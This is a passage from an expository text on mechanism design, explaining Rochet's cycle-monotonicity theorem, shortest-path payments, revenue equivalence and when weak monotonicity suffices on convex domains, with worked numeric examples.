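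The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the domain or the number of alternatives. Its only assumption about preferences is quasi-linearity, as Rochet (2024) points out in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*. The theorem also covers lotteries: if $f(v)$ lists the probability of each alternative and $v(f(w))$ stands for the expected value $v \cdot f(w)$, the same argument shows when payments can make a rule truthful in expectation.

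The argument also works when an agent's value depends on what others know, as when rival bidders have surveyed different parts of an oil field. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) includes a proof for this case. Honest reporting usually cannot be best whatever the others report, because their false reports distort the estimate of what a purchase is worth to the bidder. The requirement is therefore that honest reporting be best whatever the others know, as long as they also report honestly. With that change, the nodes, arrows and shortest paths work as before.

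Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, observe that Rochet's condition applies to every domain but gives no formula for the rules that satisfy it. A designer can use it to test a given rule, though checking all the cycles may take a lot of work. Roberts' theorem, by contrast, provides a list of candidate rules on the unrestricted domain.

### Computing the payments

Changing the third valuation from $(0, 40, 75)$ to $(0, 40, 80)$ makes the example implementable. The arrow from $V_1$ to $V_3$ grows from 75 to 80, and the arrow from $V_2$ to $V_3$ grows from 35 to 40. The cycle that had length $-5$ now has length 0, so payments exist.

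We start at $V_1$, with a payment of 0. The direct arrow to $V_2$ has length 60, but the path through $V_3$ has length $80 - 25 = 55$. The shortest path to $V_3$ is the direct arrow, with length 80. The prices of the three alternatives are therefore 0, 55 and 80. The agent's value minus the price is as follows.

| Valuation | $a_1$ at 0 | $a_2$ at 55 | $a_3$ at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1 = (0, 55, 70)$ | **0** | 0 | −10 |
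| $V_2 = (0, 60, 85)$ | 0 | **5** | 5 |
| $V_3 = (0, 40, 80)$ | 0 | −15 | **0** |

The rule always chooses an alternative that maximizes the agent's value minus the payment. An agent with any valuation on a cycle of length zero is also indifferent between the chosen alternative and one other, because every incentive constraint along the cycle holds with equality.

The detour through $V_3$ is necessary. An agent with valuation $V_2$ would pay up to 60 for $a_2$ rather than take $a_1$ for nothing. But if $a_2$ cost 60, the agent would report $V_3$ and take $a_3$ at 80, for a gain of 5 instead of 0. So $a_3$ limits the price of $a_2$ to 55, and $a_1$ limits the price of $a_3$ to 80.

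On a finite domain, the following procedure finds all the shortest paths. Rochet describes it in terms of utilities, but it works equally well with payments. It starts with the lengths of the direct arrows from the starting point, which are 0, 60 and 80 in the example. For each valuation, it then checks whether an extra step through another valuation gives a lower number, and it repeats this until nothing changes. Here the second round lowers 60 to 55 and the third changes nothing. In the original version of the example, with 75 instead of 80, the numbers fall forever because the procedure keeps going around the negative cycle.

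Shortest-path payments are the highest truthful payments possible once the payment at the starting point is fixed, because every truthful payment must stay within the limit set by each path. A seller can therefore use them to get the most revenue from a given allocation rule. Rochet adds a node for a buyer who stays out of the market and has a utility of zero. The paths from that node determine the least utility the seller must leave to each type of buyer, known as the buyer's informational rent.

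Usually each buyer has only one best path, and together these paths form a tree. If one number describes each buyer, and buyers with higher numbers always value an extra unit more, the tree is a single line. Each buyer is then tempted only by what the next buyer down the line gets, so the seller knows in advance which constraints will matter. If describing a buyer takes several numbers, the shape of the tree depends on the allocation rule. According to Rochet, this is why the techniques for finding the best auction for one item do not carry over to a seller with several different goods.

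### The agent's utility as a convex function

Rochet's theorem extends an older result about convex functions. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Let $U(v) = v(f(v)) - p(v)$ be the utility of an agent who has valuation $v$ and reports it truthfully. Since the agent always gets the best buy on a fixed price list,

$$U(v) = \max_a \,[\, v(a) - p_a \,].$$

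In the earlier VCG example, agent 1 faces prices of 8, 3 and 0 for $x$, $y$ and $z$, so $U(v)$ is the largest of $v(x) - 8$, $v(y) - 3$ and $v(z)$. Each of these expressions is affine in $v$, meaning its graph is flat, and the maximum of affine functions is always convex. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, build a general theory of truthful reporting on this observation.

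The slope of the surface gives the allocation. Where the rule chooses $y$, utility rises one for one with the agent's value for $y$ and does not change with the other two values. So the slopes in the three directions are $(0, 1, 0)$, which is the vector $f(v)$ representing the choice of $y$. With one item, the slope of $U$ is the chance of winning.

At a fold between two sheets there is no single slope, so a precise statement needs the idea of a subgradient. A vector $g$ is a subgradient of $U$ at $v$ if the flat surface through the point $(v, U(v))$ with slopes $g$ never rises above the graph of $U$. For an implementable rule, $f(v)$ is a subgradient at every $v$:

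$$U(w) \;\ge\; U(v) + f(v) \cdot (w - v) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

An agent with valuation $w$ who reports $v$ gets the alternative $f(v)$ at the price $p(v)$, just as an honest agent with valuation $v$ does. Their utilities differ only by the difference in how much they value that alternative, which is $f(v) \cdot (w - v)$. If $U(v)$ is the honest agent's utility, the liar's utility is $U(v) + f(v) \cdot (w - v)$. Truthfulness therefore requires $U(w) \ge U(v) + f(v) \cdot (w - v)$ for all $v$ and $w$ in the domain, which means that $f(v)$ is a subgradient of $U$ at $v$. Finding payments for $f$ is thus the same problem as finding a function $U$ that has $f(v)$ as a subgradient at every point $v$ of the domain.

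Rockafellar (1966) had already solved this problem in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*. He asked when a given assignment of slopes to points can come from a convex function, and his answer was a condition on cycles that he named cyclic monotonicity. He proved that the condition is sufficient by constructing the function. The construction starts from a point $v_0$ with utility 0. A step from $v_j$ to $v_{j+1}$ must raise utility by at least $f(v_j) \cdot (v_{j+1} - v_j)$, and $U(v)$ is the highest total of these guaranteed gains over all chains of steps from $v_0$ to $v$. These utilities correspond to the shortest-path payments, up to a constant.

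Rochet recalls that Rockafellar was visiting Paris while Rochet was working on his paper, and encouraged him to generalise Rockafellar's result. That result, which is about slopes, covers the case where an agent's value for an outcome is an inner product of two vectors. Rochet showed that the same condition works however the value depends on the agent's type and the outcome.

If a single agent's rule is implementable on a small domain, the convex function can be used to extend it to a larger one. An agent whose valuation lies outside the domain can face the same price list, and giving that agent a best buy from the list keeps the mechanism truthful. Frongillo and Kash prove a parallel result about paying forecasters for honest probabilities. A payment scheme that works for a limited set of beliefs always extends to mixtures of those beliefs, so excluding the mixtures gives the designer no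 extra freedom. The rule in the original three-valuation example cannot be extended this way because it has no price list.

### Adding up utility along a path

Since $f(v)$ is the slope of $U$, one can recover differences in utility by adding up slopes. Suppose that the domain contains the whole straight line from $w$ to $v$. Then

$$U(v) - U(w) = \int_0^1 f\big(w + t(v - w)\big) \cdot (v - w)\, dt.$$

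Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, derive this formula from Rockafellar's work. When there is one item and $w = 0$, it reduces to the area under the curve in Myerson's theorem. If a path of several straight segments connects $w$ to $v$, the sum over the segments gives the difference. Every such path must give the same sum, so the sum around a closed loop must be zero.

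Bikhchandani and colleagues extend their example to show what happens when this fails. The domain is now the three sides of the triangle with corners $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$, with $V_3 = (0, 40, 75)$ again. The rule chooses $a_1$ on the side from $V_1$ to $V_3$, $a_3$ on the side from $V_3$ to $V_2$, and $a_2$ on the side from $V_2$ to $V_1$. At each corner it chooses the same alternative as before. Weak monotonicity still holds, and the domain is now connected.

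Suppose the agent's valuation moves around the triangle. From $V_1$ to $V_3$ the agent gets $a_1$, which is always worth 0, so utility does not change. From $V_3$ to $V_2$ the agent gets $a_3$, whose value rises from 75 to 85, so utility rises by 10. From $V_2$ back to $V_1$ the agent gets $a_2$, whose value falls from 60 to 55, so utility falls by 5. Utility does not jump at the corners, because an agent can always report a valuation very close to their own and do almost as well as an agent who has it. The agent therefore returns to $V_1$ with 5 more utility than at the start, which is impossible. If the value of $a_3$ under $V_3$ is 80 instead of 75, utility rises by only 5 on the second side, the total change is zero, and prices of 0, 55 and 80 for $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ work along the whole triangle.

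Rockafellar described cyclic monotonicity as a discrete substitute for two classical conditions. A smooth convex function never curves downwards, and its slopes total zero around any closed loop. The pairwise test corresponds only to the first condition, because it ensures that the slope does not fall along any straight line but does not constrain loops. On a convex domain with finitely many alternatives, however, a rule that passes the pairwise test everywhere also satisfies the loop condition.

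A rule based on rotation can satisfy weak monotonicity but not cycle monotonicity. Suppose that an agent values two divisible goods at $x_1$ and $x_2$ per unit, and the rule sets the quantities by turning the point $(x_1, x_2)$ anticlockwise through a fixed angle of up to 90 degrees. A negative quantity means that the agent gives up some of that good. The rule is weakly monotone because the change in quantities never points against the change in values. But if the values move anticlockwise in small steps around a circle centred on zero, truthful payments would have to raise the agent's utility at every step. The agent would then return to the same values with higher utility, which is impossible.

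A small rotation can pass the test on every short cycle and still fail on a longer one. In *Fitzpatrick functions, cyclic monotonicity and Rockafellar's antiderivative*, Bartz, Bauschke and colleagues (2005) give a simple proof that a rotation through $180/n$ degrees passes on every cycle of $n$ reports but fails on some cycle of $n + 1$. They credit the result to Asplund. Rockafellar had thought it plausible that cycles of $d + 1$ points would be enough in $d$ dimensions, which would mean three points in the plane. A rotation through 60 degrees disproves this, because it passes on every cycle of three points but fails on the four corners of a square.

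### When the payments are unique

A rule satisfies revenue equivalence if the designer's only freedom is to charge an entry fee, which adds the same amount to every price on an agent's list. The name comes from auction theory, where many auction formats earn the same amount on average because they allocate the item in the same way.

The graph shows exactly when this happens. Let $d(w, v)$ be the infimum of the lengths of all paths from $w$ to $v$. Every truthful payment rule must respect the limits in both directions, so

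$$-d(v, w) \;\le\; p(v) - p(w) \;\le\; d(w, v).$$

Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2009), in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, prove that the payments are unique up to a constant if and only if $d(w, v) = -d(v, w)$ for every pair of valuations. If these two limits on $p(v) - p(w)$ are equal, they determine the difference, so the payments are unique up to a constant. Conversely, the shortest-path payments from any starting point are truthful, so if payments are unique up to a constant, those starting from $w$ and those starting from $v$ differ by a constant. Their difference is $0 - d(v, w)$ at $w$ and $d(w, v) - 0$ at $v$, so $d(w, v) = -d(v, w)$.

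In the example with $V_3 = (0, 40, 80)$, a cycle of length zero passes through all three nodes. The distances between any two nodes in opposite directions therefore sum to zero, and the prices 0, 55 and 80 are unique up to a constant, even though the domain is just three separate points. If the value 80 rises to 85, the cycle has length 5 and the prices can vary. If $a_1$ is free, the highest prices that work are 60 for $a_2$ and 85 for $a_3$, given by the shortest paths from $V_1$, and the lowest are 55 and 80, given by the shortest paths back to $V_1$. An agent with valuation $V_2$ or $V_3$ pays 5 less under the lowest prices.

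Entry fees are the only freedom in the payments on a connected domain. Heydenreich and colleagues prove this with round trips, for finitely many alternatives and values that change continuously with the agent's type. Fix a valuation $v_0$, and consider the shortest round trip from $v_0$ to $v$ and back. Its length depends only on the alternative that $v$ leads to, so it takes only finitely many values. Neighbouring valuations have almost the same value for every alternative, so stepping from one to the other and back adds almost nothing to a round trip. Since the length changes only slightly between neighbours and takes only finitely many values, it must be constant on a connected domain. The round trip from $v_0$ to itself has length zero, so all the others do too.

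With a continuum of alternatives, payments can fail to be unique even on a connected domain. Heydenreich and colleagues consider a supplier who divides one unit of a good among several retailers. A retailer with demand $t$, between 0 and 1, loses 1 per unit of unmet demand and gains nothing from receiving more than $t$. Suppose the rule always gives the first retailer exactly what it reports. If the supplier charges this retailer nothing, truthful reporting is optimal, because asking for less leaves some demand unmet and asking for more gains nothing. Truthful reporting is also optimal if the supplier pays the retailer $1 - t$ for reporting $t$. Asking for less then raises the payment by exactly the loss from unmet demand, and asking for more only lowers the payment. The two payment rules differ by an amount that depends on the retailer's report.

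The freedom comes from a kink in the retailer's value at exactly the quantity it receives. With that quantity fixed, a slightly higher demand reduces the retailer's value by the amount of the increase, while a slightly lower demand leaves it unchanged. The honesty constraint therefore allows the retailer's utility to fall with demand at any rate from 0 to 1.

Other rules in the same market do satisfy revenue equivalence. One divides the good in proportion to the reported demands, even if some retailers then get more than they asked for. If the supplier instead caps each share at the retailer's demand and keeps the rest, revenue equivalence fails again. These rules all have the same domain, so no theorem about the domain alone can distinguish them. The distances in the graph can distinguish them because they also depend on the allocation rule.

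## Why weak monotonicity is enough on convex domains

On any domain, an allocation rule can be made truthful with payments if and only if it satisfies cycle monotonicity, which must hold on every cycle of reports. On a large class of domains, comparing pairs of reports is enough. Saks and Yu proved the general result in 2005. If there are finitely many alternatives and every agent's domain is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its valuations, then a deterministic allocation rule is implementable if and only if it is weakly monotone.

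Many natural domains are convex. Any domain defined by linear inequalities is convex, because if two valuations satisfy a linear inequality, their weighted averages do too. Examples are the unrestricted domain, the domain of bidders who never value a bundle less than a part of it, and the domain of bidders who value each further unit of a good no more than the one before.

Long cycles still matter on a convex domain. But a rule with a negative cycle of any length must also fail the pairwise test somewhere, perhaps at a valuation that is not on the cycle. In the earlier example with three valuations, the rule chooses $a_1$ at $V_1 = (0, 55, 70)$, $a_2$ at $V_2 = (0, 60, 85)$ and $a_3$ at $V_3 = (0, 40, 75)$. Every pair passes, but the cycle $V_1 \to V_3 \to V_2 \to V_1$ has length $-5$. A convex domain that contains these three valuations also contains

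$$V_4 = 0.4\,V_1 + 0.4\,V_2 + 0.2\,V_3 = (0, 54, 77).$$

The rule has to choose something at $V_4$, and every choice violates weak monotonicity.

| Choice at $V_4$ | Conflicts with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $V_3$, which gets $a_3$ | The advantage of $a_3$ over $a_1$ is 77 under $V_4$, more than the 75 under $V_3$ |
| $a_2$ | $V_1$, which gets $a_1$ | The advantage of $a_2$ over $a_1$ is 54 under $V_4$, less than the 55 under $V_1$ |
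| $a_3$ | $V_2$, which gets $a_2$ | The advantage of $a_3$ over $a_2$ is 23 under $V_4$, less than the 25 under $V_2$ |

We can use the negative cycle to find $V_4$. In the graph with one node for each alternative, the arrows $a_1 \to a_3$, $a_3 \to a_2$ and $a_2 \to a_1$ have lengths 75, −25 and −55. If a valuation's advantage for $b$ over $a$ exceeds the length of the arrow from $a$ to $b$, some other valuation receives $b$ with a smaller advantage, so a weakly monotone rule cannot give this one $a$. A valuation's advantages around a cycle always add up to zero, while the three lengths add up to −5, so the advantages can exceed all three lengths at once. Those of $V_4$ exceed them by 2, 2 and 1.

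Gui and colleagues turn this into a general method. Given any negative cycle, they construct a valuation that exceeds every length along it. On the unrestricted domain this proves the theorem, because the rule cannot assign the new valuation any alternative on the cycle, and if the valuation's values for all the other alternatives are very low, the rule cannot assign it those either. On a smaller domain one must also show that the new valuation belongs to the domain, which is the hard part.

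### Smaller and smaller domains

Gui and colleagues point out that the result for the unrestricted domain also follows from Roberts' theorem. That domain is too large to describe an auction. Lavi and colleagues proved that weak monotonicity is enough when values cannot be negative and everybody knows certain rankings in advance, such as that a pair of shoes ranks above the left shoe alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues combined that work with a separate study of auctions of identical units.

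Upper limits on values complicate the proof. If all values lie between 0 and 1, no valuation can have an advantage greater than 1, so none can exceed an arrow of length 1. Gui and colleagues proved the theorem for this domain, a cube, by adding a step. Suppose that everyone who receives $b$ values it at 1 and $a$ at 0, and that the advantage of $b$ over $a$ also reaches 1, or comes arbitrarily close to it, among those who receive $a$. They then merge $b$, and any other alternative in the same position, into $a$. The merged rule is still weakly monotone and still has a negative cycle, but it has fewer alternatives, which is impossible if the original rule was the smallest counterexample. They used a similar argument for bidders who want several identical units and value each extra unit less than the one before. Bikhchandani and colleagues allowed a different upper limit for each unit.

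Each of these proofs relied on the particular shape of its domain. Saks and Yu's theorem covers all of these domains because they are convex.

### A proof for auctions

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that weak monotonicity is enough on "rich" domains, which contain every non-negative valuation consistent with a known ranking of the alternatives. Their proof writes down prices and shows that nobody wants to deviate at those prices.

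Let $\delta(k,l)$ be the length of the arrow from $l$ to $k$, which is the smallest advantage of $k$ over $l$ among the valuations that receive $k$. Among the alternatives that the agent can bring about, pick one, $K$, as a reference point, and let the price of each alternative $k$ be

$$p_k = -\delta(K,k) = \sup\{\, v(k) - v(K) : f(v) = K \,\}.$$

The price of $K$ is zero. The price of any other alternative $k$ is the largest advantage of $k$ over $K$ among the valuations for which the rule chooses $K$. This is the lowest price at which no agent with such a valuation gains by switching to $k$.

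In the earlier VCG example, agent 1 faced prices of 8, 3 and 0 for $x$, $y$ and $z$. With $z$ as the reference, the agent receives $z$ only if it values $x$ at most 8 more than $z$ and $y$ at most 3 more, so the formula gives back 8, 3 and 0. With $y$ as the reference, it gives 5, 0 and −3, the same list shifted down by 3.

These prices settle every comparison that involves $K$:

- An agent who receives $K$ does not prefer another alternative $k$, because $p_k$ is at least as large as that agent's advantage for $k$.
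- An agent who receives $k$ does not prefer $K$. By weak monotonicity, that agent's advantage for $k$ over $K$ is at least as large as the advantage of anyone who receives $K$, so it is at least $p_k$.

It remains to compare two alternatives other than $K$. Suppose that an agent with valuation $v$ receives $j$ but would rather buy $k$. The agent's value minus price is then higher for $k$ than for $j$, and it is no higher for $K$ than for $j$ because agents who receive $j$ do not prefer $K$. For instance, it could be 9 for $k$, 5 for $j$ and 3 for $K$. Now change the valuation slightly by raising the value of $j$ by 1 and the value of $K$ by 4, with all other values unchanged.

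| Value minus price | $k$ | $j$ | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $v$ | 9 | **5** | 3 |
| Under the new valuation | 9 | 6 | 7 |

At the new valuation, the rule cannot choose $j$, because the agent would then prefer $K$, and it cannot choose $K$, because the agent would then prefer $k$. Every other alternative, including $k$, has the same value as before, while the value of $j$ has risen by 1. Its advantage over $j$ has therefore fallen, so by weak monotonicity the rule cannot switch from $j$ to it. The rule has no alternative left to choose, so no agent can receive $j$ and prefer $k$. The same argument works for any numbers in this order if the increase for $j$ is small enough.

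The argument needs the new valuation to be in the domain, which it is if every list of non-negative numbers is possible. If there is a known ranking, a small correction is necessary. Suppose that $j$ is the left shoe and that the agent values the pair exactly as much as the left shoe alone. Raising only the value of the left shoe would make it worth more than the pair, which free disposal rules out. The proof therefore raises the value of the pair by the same amount, and does the same for any other alternative that is always at least as good as $j$ and currently tied with it. The rule cannot choose any of these at the new valuation, because an alternative that is always at least as good as $j$ also costs at least as much as $j$, so the agent would still prefer $K$. Bikhchandani and colleagues choose as $K$ an alternative that no other alternative always matches or beats, such as the largest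 bundle the bidder can win, so that they can raise the value of $K$ freely.

The proof does not work on a domain with upper limits, because $K$ may already have the highest value allowed. For identical units with a limit on the value of each unit, Bikhchandani and colleagues instead set a price for each unit and add these prices up. The price of the third unit, for example, is the smallest value that anyone who gets exactly three units places on the third one.

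### Straight lines

In a general convex domain, it may be impossible to raise two values and leave the rest unchanged. But the domain contains the line segment between any two of its valuations, and on a line segment weak monotonicity is equivalent to cycle monotonicity.

Consider the line from $w$ to $v$, and let $t$ run from 0 at $w$ to 1 at $v$. Let

$$g(t) = f\big(w + t(v-w)\big)\cdot(v-w),$$

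which is the rate at which the value of the alternative chosen at that point rises as the valuation moves towards $v$. Weak monotonicity implies that $g$ never falls. This is Myerson's single-item problem again, with $t$ as the bidder's value and $g$ as the chance of winning, so suitable payments exist along the line, and the area under $g$ gives the change in the agent's utility.

Müller, Perea and Wolf, in *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, express the same fact using the graph of payment limits. If a rule is weakly monotone, the direct arrow between two valuations is at least as long as any path that stops, in order, at points on the line between them. This is why extra stops shortened the path in the earlier lottery.

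One can do this with every arrow in a cycle, adding more and more stops along each side of the polygon that joins the valuations. The total length never rises, and in the limit only the integral of $f$ around the polygon matters:

$$\text{length of the cycle } v_1 \to v_2 \to \dots \to v_k \to v_1 \;\ge\; -\oint f(v)\cdot dv.$$

If this integral is zero for every polygon, no cycle can be negative. Müller and colleagues conclude that on a convex domain a rule is implementable exactly when it is weakly monotone and its integral between two valuations does not depend on the path. Their result requires honesty to be best only on average, given each agent's independent beliefs about the others, and it allows infinitely many alternatives. When the number of alternatives is finite, weak monotonicity is enough on its own because it guarantees path independence.

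### Cutting the domain and gluing it back together

Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010), in *Supplement to "Monotonicity and Implementability"*, give a short proof that weak monotonicity is enough on every convex domain. They suppose that a weakly monotone rule has a negative cycle and keep only the weighted averages of the valuations on that cycle. These averages all belong to the domain because it is convex, and they form a closed and bounded set, so it is enough to find payments on sets of this kind.

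For each alternative $k$, let $D_k$ be the set of valuations for which the value of $k$ minus the value of $l$ is at least $\delta(k,l)$ for every other alternative $l$. $D_k$ contains every valuation to which the rule assigns $k$, as well as valuations on the border to which it could equally have assigned $k$.

In the simplest case, one valuation $v^*$ belongs to all of these sets. Its advantage for $k$ over $l$ must then equal $\delta(k,l)$, because weak monotonicity prevents it from being larger. If each alternative's price is its value under $v^*$, an agent with that valuation is indifferent between all the alternatives, and the price of $k$ minus the price of $l$ is $\delta(k,l)$. Any agent who receives $k$ has an advantage for $k$ over $l$ of at least this amount, and so does not want to switch.

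In other cases no valuation belongs to all the sets. Suppose a buyer values each unit of a good at the same amount $x$, between 0 and 10. The rule gives the buyer nothing if $x$ is below 3, two units if $x$ is at least 7, and one unit in between. A buyer with $x = 3$ is on the border between zero units and one, and a buyer with $x = 7$ is on the border between one and two, but no buyer is on both borders. We can cut the domain, for instance at $x = 5$. In the lower half the rule chooses only between zero units and one, and the buyer with $x = 3$ sets the price of one unit at 3. In the upper half it chooses between one unit and two, and the buyer with $x = 7$ sets the price of the additional unit at 7. The buyer with $x = 5$ belongs to both halves and must pay the same in each, so two units cost $3 + 7 = 10$.

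With more dimensions, the cut is a flat surface. If some of the sets $D_k$ share valuations but none of these lies in another set $D_m$, a flat surface can strictly separate the shared valuations from $D_m$. This is possible because all of these sets are convex, closed and bounded. The rule never chooses $m$ on one side of the cut, and the first group of sets no longer shares a valuation on the other. Ashlagi and colleagues show by induction that finitely many such cuts leave only pieces that the simplest case covers.

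The pieces still have to fit together. Suppose that a cut divides a convex domain into $H_1$ and $H_2$, and each half has payments that work within it. On the surface where the halves meet, both sets of payments make the same rule truthful, so the agent's utilities under them differ only by a constant. Adding that constant on one side makes them agree. Now take $v_1$ in $H_1$ and $v_2$ in $H_2$. The line between them crosses the shared surface at some point, so the difference in utility between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is the area under $g$ along the whole line. Since $g$ never falls, this area is at least $g(0)$, which gives

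$$U(v_2) - U(v_1) \;\ge\; f(v_1)\cdot(v_2 - v_1).$$

This is the subgradient inequality again, so an agent with valuation $v_2$ does not gain by reporting $v_1$. The same argument works in the other direction.

This proof also works for some rules and domains that Saks and Yu's theorem leaves out. The rule may choose lotteries, provided that it uses only finitely many. Each lottery acts like an additional alternative whose value is an average of the other alternatives' values. The domain may also be non-convex, as long as adding its limit points makes it convex. If agents can report only fractions, for example, the limit points fill in all the other real numbers. Ashlagi and colleagues extend the rule to each limit point by assigning an alternative that the rule chooses at reports arbitrarily close to that point, which preserves weak monotonicity. A grid of whole-dollar values has no limit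 points to fill its gaps, so the theorem does not apply to it, however small a dollar is compared with the values.

### Triangles and local tests

Another proof fills in a cycle with triangles. Archer and Kleinberg (2014), in *Truthful germs are contagious*, show that a rule on a convex domain is implementable if and only if it satisfies two local conditions. Weak monotonicity must hold between each valuation and those close to it, and the rule must be vortex-free, meaning that its integral around every sufficiently small triangle is zero. The theorem holds for any number of alternatives.

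Archer and Kleinberg, in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, sketch the proof. By the argument about straight lines, it is enough to show that the integral around every polygon is zero. A polygon with corners $v_1, \dots, v_k$ splits into the triangles $v_1v_2v_3$, $v_1v_3v_4$ and so on, which can be subdivided until the vortex-free condition applies to each piece. The integral around each small triangle is then zero. When these integrals are added, every interior side appears twice, in opposite directions, and cancels. Only the integral around the polygon remains, so it is also zero. Convexity ensures that the domain contains all of these triangles.

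It follows that if every valuation in a convex domain has a neighbourhood on which some payments make the rule truthful, then some payments make it truthful on the whole domain. The payments may differ from one neighbourhood to the next. This gives a quick proof of Saks and Yu's theorem. Since there are finitely many alternatives, every valuation $x$ has a neighbourhood on which the rule chooses only alternatives that it also chooses arbitrarily close to $x$. Let the price of each such alternative $a$ be $x(a)$. Suppose the rule chooses $a$ at a valuation $v$ in this neighbourhood, and let $b$ be another of these alternatives. The rule chooses $b$ at valuations $w$ arbitrarily close to $x$, and weak monotonicity gives $w(b) - w(a) \ge v(b) - v(a)$. Letting $w$ tend to $x$ gives $x(b) - x(a) \ge v(b) - v(a)$, so at these prices an agent with valuation $v$ does at least as well with $a$ as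 with $b$.

If there is a continuum of outcomes, a rule can be weakly monotone without being vortex-free. Suppose an agent buys amounts of two divisible goods, and these amounts change smoothly with the agent's values. The rule is vortex-free only if a small rise in the value of good 2 has the same effect on the amount of good 1 as an equal rise in the value of good 1 has on the amount of good 2. Under the anticlockwise rotation described earlier, one of these effects is negative and the other is positive, so no payments make the rule truthful even though it is weakly monotone.

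Archer and Kleinberg suggest using weak monotonicity to design algorithms. A program with if-then statements divides the possible reports into regions and follows a different procedure in each. If each procedure is truthful within its region and the regions have reasonably simple boundaries, the designer only has to check weak monotonicity between nearby reports on opposite sides of a boundary. Saks and Yu's theorem covers the special case in which all reports in a region lead to the same alternative.

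A related result applies when the payments are already given. Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, shows that on a convex domain, if nobody gains from a small lie, nobody gains from any lie. If an agent never gains from a small lie, the agent's utility is convex near every point on the line between any two valuations. It is therefore convex along the whole line, so the bound that rules out a small lie at one point also rules out larger ones.

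### Two dimensions are enough

Every triangle lies in a plane, so a rule that is truthful on every two-dimensional slice of a convex domain is truthful on all of it. Archer and Kleinberg deduce this from their theorem, and it holds even with infinitely many dimensions or alternatives. Weak monotonicity is the corresponding condition for one-dimensional slices, and it is enough when there are finitely many alternatives.

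Berger, Muller and Naeemi (2017), in *Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments*, prove the same for agents whose values are not linear in the information the designer wants. A few numbers, such as the coordinates of their home, might describe an agent, and the value of each outcome may depend on them in a complicated way. If the set of possible descriptions is convex, a rule is implementable exactly when it is implementable on every two-dimensional convex subset. If there are also finitely many outcomes and the values change continuously with the description, one-dimensional subsets are enough.

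With curved values, however, weak monotonicity may not guarantee that a rule is implementable, even on a line. *Convex Choice* (2024) builds on this work to show when it does. Along every line between two descriptions, the difference between the values of any two outcomes must not both rise and fall. For example, if each citizen's loss from a public project is the square of its distance from their home, the difference between the losses from two sites is a linear function of the home's coordinates, so the condition holds.

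If the loss is the distance itself, the condition fails. Suppose the sites are at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and the homes lie along the line $(0, s)$. The advantage of the site at $(0,0)$ is $\sqrt{4 + s^2} - |s|$, which rises from near zero for homes far to the south to 2 at $s = 0$, then falls back towards zero for homes far to the north. If the homes and sites all lie on a single street, the condition holds, because the difference between the distances to two sites never switches between rising and falling along the street.

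## Where weak monotonicity stops being enough

Weak monotonicity guarantees that a rule can be made truthful with payments if the closure of the domain is convex and the rule uses finitely many outcomes. If either condition fails, a weakly monotone rule may have no payments that make it truthful.

### A hole in the domain

Bikhchandani and colleagues define a rule on the three sides of the triangle with corners $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$. The rule is weakly monotone and its domain is connected, but no payments make it truthful. Such payments would have to raise the agent's utility by 5 on a trip around the triangle, which is impossible because the trip ends at the valuation where it began.

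Ashlagi and colleagues build a similar rule on the plane with the inside of a triangle removed. An agent has values $(v_1, v_2)$ for two goods, and the rule assigns a quantity of each good, which is negative if the agent gives some up. In the simplest version, the triangle has corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and three regions surround it.

| Valuations in the region | Vector | Valuation on its border |
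|---|---|---|
| $v_2 \ge 0$ and $v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| $v_2 \ge v_1$ and $v_1 + v_2 \le 1$ | $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $v_2 \le 0$ and $v_2 \le v_1$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1, -1)$ |

Each border valuation receives the vector in its row. Every pair of reports passes the test. For example, the vectors in the top two rows differ by $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so the test requires $v_1 + v_2$ to be at least as large in the top region as in the middle one. This holds because the line $v_1 + v_2 = 1$ separates the two regions. The other two borders work the same way.

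However, no prices work on all three borders. On the border $v_2 = 0$, the vectors $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ are both worth nothing to the agent, so they must have the same price. The same is true of $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0,0)$ on the border $v_1 = v_2$, so all three vectors must have the same price. But on the border $v_1 + v_2 = 1$, $(0,1)$ is worth $\tfrac12$ more than $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so it must cost $\tfrac12$ more.

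The three border valuations give the same contradiction without prices. Paired with their own vectors, they give values of 0, $\tfrac12$ and 0, which total $\tfrac12$. If $(0,1)$ is instead paired with the vector of $(2,0)$, $(-1,-1)$ with the vector of $(0,1)$, and $(2,0)$ with the vector of $(-1,-1)$, the total is $1 + 0 + 0 = 1$, so the cycle has length $-\tfrac12$. With consistent prices, the three borders would meet at a single point. Here they leave a gap, which is the missing triangle.

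We can turn the vectors into lotteries by adding $(\tfrac12, 0)$ to each and halving the result. This gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12)$, $(0, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14, 0)$, whose entries are the probabilities of receiving each good. The entries of each vector add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent gets nothing. Adding the same vector to every outcome doesn't affect weak monotonicity or cycle monotonicity, because both depend only on differences between outcomes. Halving the outcomes halves the length of every cycle, so the bad cycle now has length $-\tfrac14$.

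Even on a domain without a hole, weak monotonicity can fail to guarantee that payments can make a rule truthful. *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?* (Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy, 2021) gives an example on a V-shaped domain. The domain consists of two line segments, from $P = (0, 1, -1)$ to $Q = (-1, 0, 1)$ and from $P$ to $R = (1, -1, 0)$, where the three numbers are the agent's values for $a$, $b$ and $c$. The rule chooses $a$ on the segment from $P$ to $R$, including $P$ but not $R$. It chooses $c$ at $R$ and $b$ on the rest of the domain.

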